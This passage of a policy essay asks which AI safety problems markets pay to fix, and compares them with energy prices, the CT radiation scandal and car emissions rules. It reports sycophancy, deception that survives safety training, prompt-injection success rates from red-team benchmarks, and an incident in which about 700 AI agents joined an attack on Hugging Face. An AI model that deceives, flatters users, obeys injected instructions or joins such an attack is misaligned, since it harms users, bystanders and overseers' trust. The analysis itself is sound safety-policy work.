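The failures that RLHF left are mostly ones that raters can't see or don't mind. As models take on harder work, people find it more difficult to tell a correct answer from a convincing one, which is known as the scalable oversight problem. A rater who can't follow a long legal argument may reward whichever version sounds more confident. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is another example. Delaney and colleagues describe chatbots that claim to share a user's opinions and are more likely to repeat a common misconception to someone who seems less educated. Strauss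 and colleagues list sycophancy among the harmful side effects that alignment research has overlooked. RLHF may also leave deliberate deception in place. In one experiment that Delaney and colleagues cite, models trained to deceive generally kept deceiving after safety training.

The original invention looks autonomous in Hicks's terms, because its inventors were working on safety several years before chatbots became a large business. Once there was demand, companies paid to adopt the method widely and improve it, including by having AI systems do some of the rating, which reduces the need for expensive human judgement. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour techniques like these because they pay off quickly. One alternative for harder questions is debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. It is aimed directly at the oversight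 problem, but in 2024 it was still too undeveloped to help with products on sale.

The history of RLHF supports the fairly narrow claim that customers will pay to spread and refine a safety technique when it also improves the product, and that their money pays mainly for fixing the failures they can see.

### Prompt injection: willing payers and no complete fix

The victims of prompt injection are often the customers themselves, and few people would keep paying for an agent that had sent their tax documents to a stranger. OpenAI called defence against these attacks "one of our top priorities" in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It had trained an AI system to look for weaknesses in its browser agent, retrained the agent on the results, and sent the improved version to all users. The post also conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever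 be fully 'solved'".

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reached a similar view two weeks earlier. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a website form and the site's database carries it out. Programmers can reliably prevent this by making the database treat whatever a visitor types as data and never as an instruction. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, but the model can make mistakes in applying what it learned. David C therefore advises companies to restrict what an agent can do, and to consider not using a language model at all if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

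His comparison also distinguishes failing to adopt a fix from not having a complete one. Attacks on website databases peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, because few websites that relied on databases had protected themselves. Companies that neglect prompt injection may repeat that history, but this time some of the problem would remain even if every company adopted the best known methods.

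How much risk would remain depends on the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, and sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and roughly 3% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. The participants knew more about their targets than a real attacker usually would, so the rates don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, which suggests that developers can't rely on general progress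 to solve the problem.

Gray Swan later built a harder benchmark from new scenarios, and Anthropic published results on it in July 2026. An attacker who made one attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and one who made up to 15 succeeded 2.0% of the time. With up to 15 attempts, the success rate was 5.5% against Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

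That benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, which Anthropic warns can give a false sense of security because real attackers adapt. Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker that had learned from earlier models and got 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. With extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8. Extra safeguards cut the rate for Opus 5 to 0.18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 4 of the 40 tasks.

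The largest improvement has been in browsers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that in May 2026 Opus 4.8 was hijacked 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 test scenarios. That is a very good result, but it can't rule out an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

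In older tests, attackers' success depended heavily on the setting. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 63% attack success rate after 100 attempts on another Gray Swan test. These tests differ too much to form a single trend, but where the same test covers successive models, the improvement is large.

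Even a low success rate can leave many victims, because a single malicious web page can affect every vulnerable agent that reads it. If attackers made a million attempts at a 0.2% success rate, 2,000 would work. A bank might reasonably find that unacceptable, while someone using an agent to compare hotel prices might not care.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have customers who want this problem solved, yet their best results on the Gray Swan benchmark differ by a factor of ten. If the state of the science were the only obstacle, their rates would probably be similar. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, so an independent replication would be useful. It tested Claude without extra safeguards but tested its rivals through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference shouldn't have favoured Claude.

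Competition could narrow the gap if buyers could compare products, but at the moment they often can't. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in only one setting and only with known attacks, while Anthropic's gave separate results for several settings. A travel agency that wants the safest agent would struggle to choose between the two companies' products, and OpenAI gets less reward for improving in the settings it doesn't report. A requirement to publish results on a common, regularly updated test might therefore help more with this problem than another fine. It would still take a new invention to give language models a firm boundary between instructions and data.

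### Multi-agent safety after the incidents of 2026

Multi-agent safety deals with harm caused by interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs reacted to one another in ways that helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. None of the programs' owners intended this. When several companies' systems contribute to an accident, it may be unclear who is to blame, so each company expects to suffer less damage to its reputation and pay less compensation.

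A developer also can't do all the research alone. To find out how its agents behave with a rival's, it needs the rival's cooperation, which could mean revealing trade secrets or attracting scrutiny from competition authorities. In some cases the agents' owners profit from the failure. There are signs that fairly simple pricing programs have colluded to keep fuel prices high, and petrol stations have no commercial reason to pay for a fix.

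There is some demand, though, for agents that can deal safely with other agents. A travel agency would pay more for an agent that could negotiate with a hotel's agent without being tricked. Google DeepMind was studying cooperation between agents before 2024, and senior people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the board of a foundation that supports such research. Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to become more relevant to developers as agents spread, but thought that blame might remain difficult to assign.

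The 2026 incidents probably gave companies a reason to pay for solving one part of the problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. All of the agents were OpenAI's, so nobody had to work out which developer was responsible. Any company that runs large numbers of its own agents now has a clear reason to study what they do together. It might adopt existing methods to isolate them better, or invent ways to detect and prevent dangerous cooperation. The incident gave developers much less reason to study accidents between different companies' agents, because blame for those is still hard to assign.

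### Eight problems by payer and technical opening

The table below applies the two questions to eight problems. The placements are judgements, and a new law, a serious accident or new research could change any of them.

The best target for a new incentive is probably preventing the use of AI to help make biological weapons. Most of the victims would not be customers, although fear of scandal gives developers some reason to act. Unlearning is a possible technical fix. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which it reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous biology and hacking almost to the level of guessing, with little loss of general ability. The low score is weaker evidence than if someone determined to recover the knowledge had tried and failed, but it gives developers a starting point.

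| Problem | Who already pays? | Technical opening | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that ignore what the user asked | Customers | Strong | Buyers notice at once, and RLHF greatly reduced the problem |
| False statements presented as fact | Customers, and deployers who face legal claims | Partial | Companies published nearly as much on accuracy as universities did, but some research on honesty is still theoretical |
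| Prompt injection | Customers and developers | Partial | Success rates have fallen sharply, but models have no firm boundary between instructions and data |
| Sycophancy | Few people, since many users enjoy agreement | Partial | Researchers can measure it, but training on ratings may reward it |
| AI work too complex for people to check | Developers, though without much urgency | Early | Debate and similar methods may need years of research |
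| Help with biological weapons | Developers, mainly to protect their reputation | Promising | Unlearning did well in a test, but most possible victims are not customers |
| Misinformation and emotional dependence | Almost nobody | Unclear | The harm falls on outsiders or on users who keep paying, and companies hold the data |
| Accidents between different developers' agents | Almost nobody | Early | Blame is hard to assign, and research requires rivals to cooperate |

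## How prices and accidents redirect research

A legislator who has found a problem that an incentive might help with then needs to know how much research a given rise in cost will produce and how long it will take. The best measurements come from energy. Fuel prices rose steeply in the 1970s for reasons that had little to do with inventors, and economists later used product and patent records to see how inventors responded.

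### Air conditioners from the Sears catalogue

The three economists who argued that markets doubly underprovide clean technology had earlier tested Hicks's idea on household appliances. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999), collected the prices and specifications of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters from Sears catalogues going back to 1958. For central air conditioners, the simplest case, they estimated this equation:

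ln k = α + β₁ ln f + β₂ ln c

Here k is the cost of making a model, f is the energy it uses and c is its cooling capacity. β₁ is negative, because a machine that uses less energy costs more to build. Newell and colleagues let α and β₁ change with time and with energy prices, which let them separate three kinds of improvement. If α falls, every model becomes cheaper to make. If β₁ moves towards zero, saving energy in particular becomes cheaper. Even if neither changes, manufacturers can offer more of the efficient models they already know how to build, which is closer to adoption than to invention. The equation used energy prices from three years earlier, because redesigning a product line takes about that long.

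Higher energy prices had no detectable effect on the overall pace of progress. They steered that progress towards saving energy for some products but not others, and they changed which of the feasible models went on sale. Newell and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level.

| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
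|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in average efficiency, 1973–1993 | 30% | 59% (to 1988) | 11% |
| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| Share due to efficiency standards | 24% | Not estimated | 68% |
| Share due to neither | 43% | 62% | −10% |

The shares don't add up to 100% because the effects interact. Most of the improvement in central air conditioners had causes other than energy prices, but water heaters would have become slightly less efficient without higher prices and standards.

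Labels seem to have greatly strengthened the effect of energy prices on appliance efficiency. A 1975 US law required manufacturers to show buyers how much energy an appliance used. Before room air conditioners had labels, energy prices had almost no effect on the efficiency of the models on sale (an estimate of 0.001, where theory predicts 1). Afterwards the estimate was about 1.2. For water heaters it rose from 0.3 to 0.6. Because something else might have changed at the same time, Newell and colleagues checked central air conditioners, which had no labels in those years, and found only a small, statistically insignificant difference between the two periods. But the efficiency of central air conditioners had responded strongly to prices all along, perhaps because people think harder about a bigger purchase, so labels aren't always necessary.

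These results also include changes that weren't inventions. Newell and colleagues measured the average efficiency of the models on sale, which rises when shops stop stocking the least efficient ones. The efficiency standards appear to have worked mainly this way. This saves electricity but doesn't meet the test, which requires a new technique.

### What a 10% price rise buys

Patents measure invention more directly. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate the effect of energy prices on research. An earlier draft with the same title (Popp 1999) sorted energy patents into 22 technologies, such as solar power and the reuse of industrial waste heat. It left out foreign inventors and government agencies, and measured each technology's share of all successful American applications so that a general boom in patenting wouldn't look like a response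 to energy prices.

Some of the reactions were very fast. American inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Across the technologies he studied, Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, a review of his own research, reports a long-run elasticity of 0.354. This means that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increases energy patenting by about 3.4%, and a doubling of prices increases it by about 28%. More than half of the effect arrives within five years. (Popp gives a mean lag of 3.71 years and a median of 4.86, but his formula produces these figures the other way round, so half the effect should arrive in a little under four years.)

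Other estimates are similar or larger. Ley, Stucki and Woerter examined industries in 18 OECD countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, the number of green patents was 3.4% higher, and the ratio of green to other patents was 4.8% higher. ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), a summary by an American think tank, cites a study in which a 10% rise in fuel prices increased clean innovation by 10% and cut dirty innovation by 6%. Both results fit the theory of directed technical change. All these studies suggest that inventors respond to prices, but the effects are too small for a 10% charge to transform a field.

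The response can also fade while the price is still high. Energy prices peaked in 1981, but patenting in most of the technologies Popp studied peaked in the late 1970s. He attributes this to diminishing returns, since inventors find the easier improvements first. His evidence is that later inventors became less likely to cite new energy patents, which suggests that each new patent gave them less to build on. When he replaced his measure of useful knowledge with a time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce research. Mowery and Rosenberg had complained that studies of demand ignored the state of science. Popp partly answers them by measuring both, and he found that both had strong effects.

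Popp also reports that in energy-intensive industries, the median energy patent saved users $14.5 million in the long run, while the industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. An inventor who expected those savings would have needed to keep about 16% of them to break even. Large savings were likely in these industries, so the break-even share is probably higher elsewhere.

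### Scrubbers and the aim of research

A policy can also change what inventors try to achieve. Scrubbers remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired power stations. Amendments to the US Clean Air Act in 1977 required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the gas. The requirement was partly meant to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal by discouraging power companies from buying cleaner coal instead. In 1990 Congress replaced this rule with tradable permits. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted, and a plant that emitted less than its allowance could sell its spare permits.

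Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, compared scrubber patents from the two periods with the performance of the power plants that used them. Patenting was higher under the old rule, although some economists expect markets to produce more innovation. But the patents from that period made scrubbers cheaper to run without making them remove more sulphur. A power company gained nothing by removing 91% of its sulphur when the law required 90%, and it might have feared that regulators would raise the requirement if it did.

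Under the permit system, every extra ton removed was worth money. The new patents continued to lower running costs and also improved the scrubbers' removal efficiency by 1.71% for each year's worth of new knowledge. In 1995, the first year of trading, power companies installed 11 new scrubbers with removal efficiencies of at least 95%.

*Pollution Markets Haven't Stimulated Innovation* (2012), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes research by Margaret Taylor of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on two American permit markets, including this one. Taylor concluded that they had not stimulated innovation and may have slowed it. She also found that, before trading began, analysts had overestimated what permits would be worth. If permits are cheaper than expected, a better scrubber earns its inventor less.

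The two findings are compatible because Taylor's conclusion is about how much innovation there was, while Popp's main result is about what it achieved. Popp suggests that permits reduced the number of firms that needed to innovate. A power company could buy another company's permits or switch to low-sulphur coal, and just over half of the reduction in pollution in 1995 came from switching fuels. A travel agency makes the same kind of choice when it restricts its chatbot to baggage rules. These choices reduce pollution or bad advice at a lower cost, but they also lead to less research.

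For AI, this suggests that how a policy measures harm will affect what developers invent. If a model only has to pass a fixed safety test, developers have good reason to look for cheaper ways to pass. A charge on each harmful incident would reward them for making the model safer than the test requires, provided someone can count the incidents.

### The overdoses at Cedars-Sinai

Nobody charges AI developers for each unit of harm, as electricity companies charge for each unit of power, so an accident that frightens buyers may be a closer comparison. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, studied one involving CT scanners, which combine many X-rays into detailed pictures of the inside of the body. A chest CT scan uses about 350 times the radiation dose of a chest X-ray, according to the US Food and Drug Administration.

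On 8 October 2009, the FDA warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. The hospital had made the mistake the year before, when it changed a scanner's settings so doctors could see blood flow more clearly. The *New York Times* then published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years. The FDA learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It concluded that the manufacturers, GE and Toshiba, had broken no rules, because the machines were safe if people used them as instructed.

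Patients and doctors became much more worried. In a 2002 survey, 3% of patients believed that CT scans could increase their lifetime risk of cancer, compared with 25% in a 2010 survey. The scientific evidence had hardly changed, so this case helps separate the effect of buyers' fear from the effect of new knowledge.

Galasso and Luo compared patent applications before and after 2010 in eight categories related to reducing radiation risk and 132 other categories for the same kinds of machines. Their difference-in-differences study assumes that the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the scandal. On that assumption, each safety category would have had about 1.63 applications a year after 2010. It had 1.78 more, a rise of about 110%.

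The exact size of the increase is uncertain. Manufacturers may have moved researchers from image quality to safety, which would widen the gap without adding research overall. When Galasso and Luo used other medical devices for comparison, they found increases of 56% to 87%. When they excluded every company that patented in both fields, which removed more than half of the safety patents, they still found a 36% increase. Galasso and Luo (2020), in *Online Appendices*, also report statistical models better suited to small counts, whose estimates imply increases of about 60% in one case and 100% in another. The share of patents in the other categories that listed radiation safety as a secondary subject also rose, from 9% in 2005–2009 to 19% in 2010–2015.

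After 2010, manufacturers also submitted about 30% more radiation-based diagnostic devices for FDA clearance than expected based on the comparison group. Nearly all of the increase came from applications that mentioned "dose" in their safety summaries.

### Easy fixes and a method from the 1970s

Galasso and Luo describe most of the CT manufacturers' responses as easy fixes that required little research, such as a display of the dose, an alert when it was too high, and software to record it. The industry association published a standard for dose checks in October 2010, a year after the scandal, and later standards followed the FDA's recommendations.

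The other response was iterative reconstruction, a different way to turn X-ray data into a picture. It starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step, so it can work with much noisier data and cut the dose by up to 90%. For more than 30 years, scanners had instead used filtered back projection, which is fast but needs a high dose for a sharp image. Researchers had introduced iterative reconstruction in the 1970s, when CT was new, but manufacturers shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice, compared with 30 seconds for filtered back projection.

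After the scandal, manufacturers invested heavily in it, but it was still slower and its images looked artificial. By one estimate, radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them. Two industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that before 2009, doctors had mostly asked manufacturers to help them "see more stuff". Afterwards, enough hospitals were willing to accept a somewhat worse picture, the equivalent of an alignment tax in AI, in exchange for less radiation.

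Regulation doesn't explain this second response well, because the FDA had recommended only the easy fixes. FDA records also confirm that the reconstruction method made large reductions possible. Of the 66 applications after 2010 that included the method, 38 mentioned dose reduction, while none of the 118 without it did.

It is less clear how much of the method's revival was induced in Hicks's sense. GE and Siemens had it in products in 2010, so they had probably been developing it before the scandal, and manufacturers said they had always worked on reducing doses. Faster computers might have brought the method back eventually. Galasso and Luo think new products arrived quickly because the technology was already available. The increase in patents is better evidence of new inventions, but it came more slowly. The gap between safety patents and other patents grew each year and became statistically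 significant only in 2013, more than three years after the first reports.

Among firms already in the market, applications for new products rose by about 60% for the five largest and 31% for the others, though the second increase is not statistically significant. GE and Siemens adopted iterative reconstruction first, followed by Toshiba and Philips in 2011 and Hitachi, the smallest of the five, in 2015. The working paper also shows a bigger increase in patents for the five largest, but the published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* describes large and small firms as similarly responsive in patenting, so the large firms' advantage was probably in getting difficult technology into products. Siemens and Philips responded even though they had no part in the accidents; their customers were just as worried.

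### When fear reduces research

A scare can also reduce innovation. In Galasso and Luo's model, products differ in quality and in risk, and a company develops those it expects to sell at a profit. When buyers become more afraid, safer products become more profitable and riskier ones less so. Research therefore shifts towards safety, but the total amount of research can rise or fall.

Suppose the scandal had made five projects on sharper, high-dose scanners unprofitable, and companies cancelled them (these numbers are invented). If there were eight promising ways to cut the dose and companies started a project on each, the total amount of research would rise. If there were only two, it would fall. Total innovation is therefore likely to rise only if existing products are much less safe than science allows. This was true of CT scanners, because a method that could cut the dose by up to 90%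 had been available for decades. Galasso and Luo add that where scientific opportunities are limited, even a large shift in demand may have no effect on technological progress, or may slow it.

Technical opportunity therefore matters more than the decision rule implies. Under that rule, the developer simply doesn't fund research on a hopeless problem. In Galasso and Luo's model, a scare about such a problem also takes money away from research on the product's other qualities, so buyers may end up with a product that is no safer and no better.

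The condition applies differently to different AI problems. Many deployers could restrict what their agents are allowed to do, so a scare about agents that do too much should produce many easy fixes. But nobody knows whether there is a way to give language models a firm boundary between instructions and data, so fear of prompt injection could instead lead customers to use agents less, leaving developers with less revenue to spend on the problem. Still, success rates for these attacks have fallen sharply, so some improvement was clearly possible, and more may be.

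### Do buyers pay for safer AI?

The CT case depended on buyers who cared about safety and acted on it. Galasso and Luo found that the number of high-radiation scans for Medicare patients fell by about 20% after 2010, compared with low-radiation X-rays. They also found that hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. If hospitals had merely lost interest in CT, replacements and upgrades should have fallen too, so the increase suggests that hospitals would pay for safety. Both effects were stronger in California and Alabama, where the six hospitals were.

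A similar test for AI would measure whether companies that read about a dangerous failure switch to a safer model or pay more for one, as well as cutting back on risky uses. A drop in use alone would show only that the failure had deterred them. Developers hold most of the records needed for this test, including contracts and usage data.

Developers' public actions are weaker evidence. Anthropic publishes comparisons of how well models resist prompt injection, and a company has little reason to do that unless it expects some customers to care. But the comparisons don't show that any customer paid more for a safer model or accepted a less capable one, as hospitals accepted stranger-looking pictures. A customer might choose a safe model because it happens to be the best at writing code.

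The appliance labels suggest why demand for safety might exist and still have little effect. Someone who buys an air conditioner pays for its electricity, but without a label they can't easily tell which model will cost less to run. Higher energy prices barely changed which room air conditioners were on sale until labels appeared. An AI deployer that can't compare the safety of AI models is in much the same position, so common test results could make a fine or a scandal more effective, as labels seem to have done for energy prices. This argument is strongest for small deployers, since a bank that spends millions on AI can run its own tests, just as buyers of central air conditioning apparently calculated running costs themselves.

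### The Hugging Face attack as a shock

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents resembles the CT scandal in some ways. It was sudden, it made a known danger much harder to ignore, and it concerns a whole class of products. If the CT pattern holds, developers uninvolved in the attack should respond too, because their customers may wonder whether the agents they use could do the same.

The two cases also differ in who was harmed and who could be blamed. Cedars-Sinai was the manufacturer's customer and the patients were its own, so it had a direct reason to want a safer scanner. Its chief executive asked the FDA for dose displays, alerts and password protection, which manufacturers later supplied. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's work. Unless customers fear being attacked themselves, or being sued when an agent they rent harms someone, the attack gives them little reason to pay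 for a fix. Hospitals could also blame a technician's settings, whereas the agents were OpenAI's own, which may damage the developer's reputation more and give it a stronger reason of its own to act.

A developer can respond to such an incident in several ways, and only some of them are evidence for induced innovation.

| Response | Nearest equivalent in the CT case | Does it count as a new technique? |
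|---|---|---|
| Pausing training or delaying a release | Ordering fewer scans | No. It prevents harm while it lasts |
| Isolating agents with existing tools, or adding alerts and permissions | Dose displays and warnings | Usually not. Most of this is adoption |
| Moving staff to safety research | Moving research budgets from image quality to dose | Not yet. It makes an invention more likely |
| Making a neglected method practical | Reviving iterative reconstruction | Yes, if the work overcomes what kept people from using it |
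| Finding a new way to detect or stop dangerous cooperation between agents | New radiation-safety patents | Yes |

An announcement can mix several of these. A company that says it has strengthened its safeguards may have switched on a filter it already had or invented a better one. To tell which, an outsider would need a description of the method and evidence of when the work began. A technique that appears a month after an accident was probably already in development, as iterative reconstruction probably was at GE and Siemens.

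The CT timetable suggests that the first changes after an AI incident will mostly be pauses and known safeguards, and that these alone are a poor measure of the incentive's effect. If inventors needed as long as they did for scanners, clear evidence of new techniques would not appear until about 2029. The real delay may be much shorter, because AI research moves faster than medical device research and doesn't have to wait for FDA clearance. But models also change faster than scanners, so by the time a fix is ready, even after only a year, nobody may be using the agents it was designed for.

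Methods for controlling AI systems that might be misaligned may be the most likely to be revived. Developers had little commercial reason to study them in 2024. Like iterative reconstruction before 2009, some of these methods probably make the product slower or more expensive, because something has to check an agent's actions before it takes them. A serious accident could make customers and developers more willing to accept the delay or expense.

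Patents won't be a good measure of invention in AI safety. Popp points out that inventors in some industries prefer secrecy, and AI developers have their own reasons to keep defences private. A public count of new techniques could therefore stay flat even if developers were inventing many.

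## Setting a standard that current technology cannot meet

When fuel prices rise or customers become frightened, each company decides how much to spend on a solution. A standard instead sets the result that companies must achieve. If existing technology can already meet the standard, companies mostly adopt it, as American appliance makers did. Legislators who want an invention therefore have to set a technology-forcing standard, which is a legal requirement that no available technology can meet at acceptable cost when they set it. Companies must then invent something that meets the standard, persuade the government to drop it, or leave the market.

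The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), a review of American vehicle rules, defines this kind of standard more narrowly, requiring that the technology has already worked in an experiment or a pilot. Such a standard speeds up a technique's move from the laboratory into use, which is much easier than inventing a new one.

### The regulator's five choices

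A regulator who wants to force a technique has to settle five things, roughly in this order:

1. What to measure. A performance standard limits the harm, for instance in grams of pollution per mile, and lets companies choose the method. A technology standard prescribes the method. The difference can be small in practice, because regulators often base a performance standard on one particular prototype, as Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, point out.
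2. How strict to be. A level that companies already reach gives them no reason to invent, and a level beyond what science allows produces only expense and a retreat. To choose well, the regulator has to judge what an industry could invent, and the people who know most about that work for the industry.
3. By when. A short deadline favours whatever companies can bolt on quickly, while a long one leaves more time for harm and for lobbying. Research can start before the deadline, or even before the law. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found that the mere anticipation of regulation stimulated invention in sulphur control for power stations, and that regulation did more than public research spending.
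4. On whom. The company that sells the product may not be the one best placed to invent the fix. In AI, the choice is mainly between developers and deployers.
5. What happens if nobody complies. A fine works against one laggard. If a whole industry misses the deadline, the government must either shut it down or back off, and the industry knows this.

### Car emissions after 1970

In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on every car sold in the county. The county's lawyers told him he couldn't until someone had perfected a satisfactory device and put it on the market. Carmakers therefore had little reason to perfect one. They met the first national limits, for 1968 models, largely by adjusting engines. Some of these changes had a drawback similar to an alignment tax in AI. According to the National Research Council, they made cars drive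 worse and burn more fuel, which encouraged people to tamper with the controls.

Congress then took the opposite approach in the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which required carmakers to cut emissions of three pollutants by 90% within about five years. They could use any technology, but nobody knew how they would achieve the cuts. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, accepted that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

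| Pollutant | Limit in grams per mile | First deadline | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4, later relaxed to 1.0 | 1976 | 1981 |

The last column, from Lee and colleagues, shows how far the government gave way. Carmakers fought the targets hard. One chapter of *Time for a U-Turn* (2017), a history of the industry's resistance by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, covers their lobbying for a one-year delay. Such lobbying was worthwhile because the Act let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for a year if companies could not meet them.

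To use that power sensibly, the EPA had to find out what was possible, but since 1969 a legal settlement had forbidden the carmakers to share their research on emission controls. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the result as an information vacuum, which the agency tried to fill with its own technical assessments and a series of hearings between 1972 and 1975. The agency set weaker interim standards for 1975 models, and in 1977 Congress postponed the final deadlines and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. The new limit of 1.0 grams per mile required a cut of about 75% instead of 90%.

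The interim standards were still strict enough to make carmakers change their cars. No new American car had a catalytic converter in 1974, but about 81% had one in 1975. These converters passed the exhaust over small amounts of platinum and similar metals, which help turn unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and water. Lead from petrol spoils the metals, so the converters would work only if the oil industry supplied unleaded petrol. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the EPA's rules requiring unleaded petrol in these cars to 1974.

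Nitrogen oxides were harder to control. The three-way catalyst removes all three pollutants at once, but only if the engine keeps the ratio of air to fuel very close to 14.7 to 1. Carmakers managed this with an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer that adjusted the fuel. By 1981, 69% of new vehicles had a three-way catalyst, fuel injection or both.

New American vehicles now emit over 99% less pollution per mile than when federal standards began, according to *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues). *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) provides direct evidence of invention. It used patents and a detailed history of the rules from 1970 to 1998, and found that both carmakers and their suppliers responded with more advanced emission controls. *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso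 and colleagues, 2010) found that suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that carmakers took the lead only gradually.

The engineer Eugene Houdry had already designed converters in the 1950s, however, and leaded petrol had kept them off the road. Like iterative reconstruction in CT scanners, the converter was a neglected method that still had to be made practical. The sensors and computers of 1981 were a bigger step, but they came 11 years after the Act. If a fix took that long to follow an AI law, it would arrive several generations of models too late.

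European regulators required new emission controls only after the controls had succeeded in the American market. Other countries therefore got much of the technology without paying to develop it, while American carmakers and drivers covered the cost. If a government forces companies to develop an AI safety technique, those companies and their customers will probably pay for work that other countries can also use.

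### Why carmakers took the threat seriously

The same companies faced a second technology-forcing rule at almost the same time, and it went much worse. In 1970 the US government's road safety regulator required "passive" protection, which works without any action by the driver, for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats by July 1974. The regulator had airbags in mind, since only 25–30% of motorists wore seat belts. The programme then stalled and restarted repeatedly for years.

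Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared the two mandates and concluded that how a government implements such a rule strongly affects the results. In an earlier version of the argument, summarised by Lee and colleagues, Gerard and Lave attributed the difference between the two to credibility. The road safety regulator could postpone its own deadline, so carmakers had a strong reason to keep pressing it for delays. The EPA could suspend its standards briefly, but a longer delay required an Act of Congress.

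Lee and colleagues aren't satisfied with the credibility explanation. Carmakers had introduced both technologies by their deadlines, airbags by 1973 and converters by 1975, and Gerard and Lave took this as a sign that the engineering was manageable in both cases. But making a system work well in every car is much harder than introducing it, especially when carmakers and suppliers have to develop it together. If airbags were simply harder to get right than converters, credibility explains less than it seems to. Two cases are too few to separate credibility from technical difficulty. Credibility still seems more useful to a legislator, who can decide who has the power to grant a delay but can't make the engineering easier.

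Enforcement was also hard to avoid. A manufacturer can't sell a car in the United States without a certificate that it meets the limits, and the EPA can order a recall if cars on the road pollute more than the test cars did. Some manufacturers later found ways to cheat the tests. Refusing to certify one company's cars while a rival's passed was a more believable threat than closing the whole car industry, which was never believable, and each company had to worry that a rival would meet the limits first.

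### A factory gas and an electric car

Factories make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its Kentucky plant had died of a rare liver cancer. The US workplace safety regulator cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to 1. The plastics industry called this impossible and forecast ruinous losses, but a federal appeals court upheld the limit in 1975 and accepted that the regulator could demand new technology. Manufacturers then quickly met the limit by sealing leaks, cleaning reactors without sending people inside, and stripping leftover gas out of the plastic for reuse. The US Office of Technology Assessment found in 1995 that compliance had cost far less than forecast.

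In 1990 California's air regulator required that zero-emission vehicles make up 2% of the largest carmakers' sales in the state by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars. A panel of battery experts reported in 1995 that suitable batteries would not be ready in time, and in 1996 the regulator dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. Later changes let carmakers meet much of the remaining requirement with very clean petrol cars and hybrids.

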